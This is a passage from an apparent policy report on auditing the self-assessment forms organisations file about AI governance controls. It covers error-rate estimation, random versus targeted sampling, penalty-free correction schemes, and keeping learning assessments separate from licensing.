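The method also becomes unreliable when organisations without the control say "yes" nearly as often as those with it, because the answers then contain very little information about who has it. If 80% of organisations without the control and 95% of those with it said "yes", a five-point error in the 80% figure would move the corrected estimate of how many have the control from 40% to 10% or 55%, depending on its direction.

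The same audits can give a more precise estimate of how many organisations have the control if auditors sort them by answer. Because 60% of organisations lack the control, auditors would need to visit about 83 at random to find 50 without it. About 68% of those that said "yes" have the control, as do about 5% of those that said "no". Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.56 × 0.68 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.40, with a margin of about 8 points. If the auditors had ignored the forms and only counted controls, they would have needed about 140 visits for the same precision. Even a form with many false answers can therefore greatly reduce the number of audits a regulator needs.

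The first formula is still useful when a regulator has forms from another sector but no audits there. Suppose only 10% of organisations in the second sector have the control, and the same proportions answer falsely as in the first. Then 36.5% will say "yes". If the regulator assumes that 68% of those answers are true, as in the first sector, it will estimate that 25% have the control. The formula gives the correct 10%, but only if respondents in both sectors are equally well informed and equally honest, which is unlikely when only one group needs a licence.

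#### Why auditing only the "yes" answers is not enough

Checking only the "yes" answers targets false yeses, which do the most harm. Its first drawback is that it misses real controls at organisations that answered "no". For every 100 organisations in the example, an auditor would find 38 real controls and miss two. If the regulator also required evidence, as in the earlier table, the auditor would find 32 and miss eight.

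The regulator also can't work out the 30% rate by auditing only the "yes" answers. The auditor would find 18 false "yes" answers, but the rate is 18 out of the 60 organisations that lack the control, and the other 42 said "no". Without checking some "no" answers, the regulator can't tell how many of them are true, and so can't calculate a rate to apply to another sector.

A company that wants fewer obligations has a reason to say that its system does not process personal data, or that a control is "not applicable". Auditors who check only "yes" answers would miss these claims, as well as any system the company left off the form. To find omitted systems, they should compare the company's list with another source, such as invoices from software suppliers.

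### Do checks make honest firms defensive?

Checks could make some answers worse. A company that expects an audit may have a lawyer write the narrowest answer it can defend, or may choose "don't know" even when it is fairly sure of the answer. Paid online workers who were used to quality checks did something similar in the quiz experiments. Honest answers can also carry legal risk, since companies that admitted weak financial controls were more likely to be sued later.

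One solution is to let organisations correct past answers without a penalty. In the earlier example, auditors check one answer in ten, and a company caught giving a false "yes" loses the point for that answer plus another 19. Suppose a company discovers that last year's "yes" was false. If it stays silent, it loses two points on average, a tenth of 20. If the regulator applies the same penalty to corrections, the company loses 20 points by correcting the answer, so it will keep quiet. If corrections carry no penalty, it loses only the one point it never deserved.

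The best evidence comes from pollution control. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the penalty for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. An amnesty therefore seems to complement enforcement rather than replace it.

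In 2011, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental records, which makes it less likely that they were only gaming the policy. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that most of the violations companies reported were minor, often failures of record-keeping. An AI regulator could likewise expect more reports of missing documents than of systems that had harmed someone.

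In a longer-running aviation scheme, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The large number of reports shows that people will use this kind of protection, but not what share of violations they report.

Protection from penalties for companies that correct their answers should end when the regulator announces whom it will audit. If companies can wait until an auditor calls, they have no reason to correct their answers earlier. The regulator should also choose most of the organisations it audits at random, because if an honest "no" triggers an audit, honest firms will bear most of the cost. Some firms will stay cautious whatever the regulator promises, because it can waive its own penalties but usually can't stop a customer from suing.

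### A procedure

These remedies work best in a particular order.

1. *List the systems and choose who answers.* Britain's GovAssure scheme starts in this way. According to the Government Security Group's *GovAssure guidance*, an organisation first describes its essential services and then identifies the critical systems behind them. It also decides how many systems to assess that year, which could let it start with the best-run ones, so for AI the regulator should choose from the list. The person who does the work should answer each question, with a second person for the most important controls. A senior manager should sign the form.

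2. *Record every unknown with an owner and a date.* The respondent marks the answer as "don't know" or "not yet checked", names the person who will find out, and sets a deadline. The American defence clause had a similar rule for known gaps, under which contractors had to state when they expected to meet all 110 requirements.

3. *Attach evidence.* For each "yes" on an important control, the respondent gives the title, date and holder of the latest record. Each "not applicable" needs a reason that an outsider can verify.

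4. *Draw the sample after the forms arrive.* If organisations know in advance which answers auditors will check, they will tidy up only those. The auditors should draw one batch at random from all answers and pick another because something looks odd, such as a "don't know" that became "yes" the day before the deadline. They must keep the two apart when they estimate error rates. If 30 of 300 random answers are false and 40 of 100 suspicious ones are, pooling them gives an error rate of 17.5% when the best estimate is 10%.

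5. *Let the organisation reply.* The defence clause gave contractors 14 business days to show that they met a requirement that the assessors had not observed.

6. *Publish the answers and how far to trust them.* Readers need the number of "yes", "no" and unknown answers, the date, and the label that shows what supports each answer. The regulator should add how many sampled answers the auditors overturned, the corrected rate for the sector with its margin of error, and who chose and paid the auditors. It can withhold details that would help an attacker.

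The fourth step is more likely to catch a company that exaggerates many answers than one that exaggerates a few. If an auditor checks five of a company's 20 answers at random, and six of the 20 are false, the auditor has an 87% chance of finding at least one false answer. If only two are false, the chance is 45%.

### A learner and a licence applicant

A small firm that fills in a form to learn needs much less than this. If it has 30 employees and two AI systems, the developer and someone who uses the systems could answer the questions separately, then spend an hour on the ones where they disagree. Each "don't know" still needs a deadline and someone to find the answer, because finding out is the point of the exercise. A colleague could pick five "yes" answers at random and ask to see the record behind each one. If three in ten of the firm's "yes" answers are false, this check will find at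 least one of them 83% of the time.

Nobody should publish this firm's answers, rank it or penalise it, since that would give it a reason to overstate how good its governance is. Vignettes are worth trying because a small firm may never have seen good governance elsewhere. If it wants an outside opinion, it and another firm could review each other's answers. GovAssure allows peer review for bodies outside its most critical group.

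For a firm whose licence depends on the form, every step should apply in full. The regulator should choose the auditor and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. The auditor should check every control that could decide the licence and sample the rest. Any "don't know" left at the deadline should count as a missing control. Penalties for a false yes should be large enough to deter firms, but each firm should first have a period to correct its earlier answers without penalty.

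Small firms can also need a licence, and the full procedure could cost them more than the AI system earns. The regulator could ask them fewer questions rather than check less. An official would learn more from ten answers with dated records, three of them verified by an auditor, than from a hundred unchecked ticks.

Self-assessments for learning should stay separate from those used for licensing. If a regulator collects forms that firms filled in privately for their own learning and later uses them to decide on licences, firms will answer the next one as if it were a licence application.
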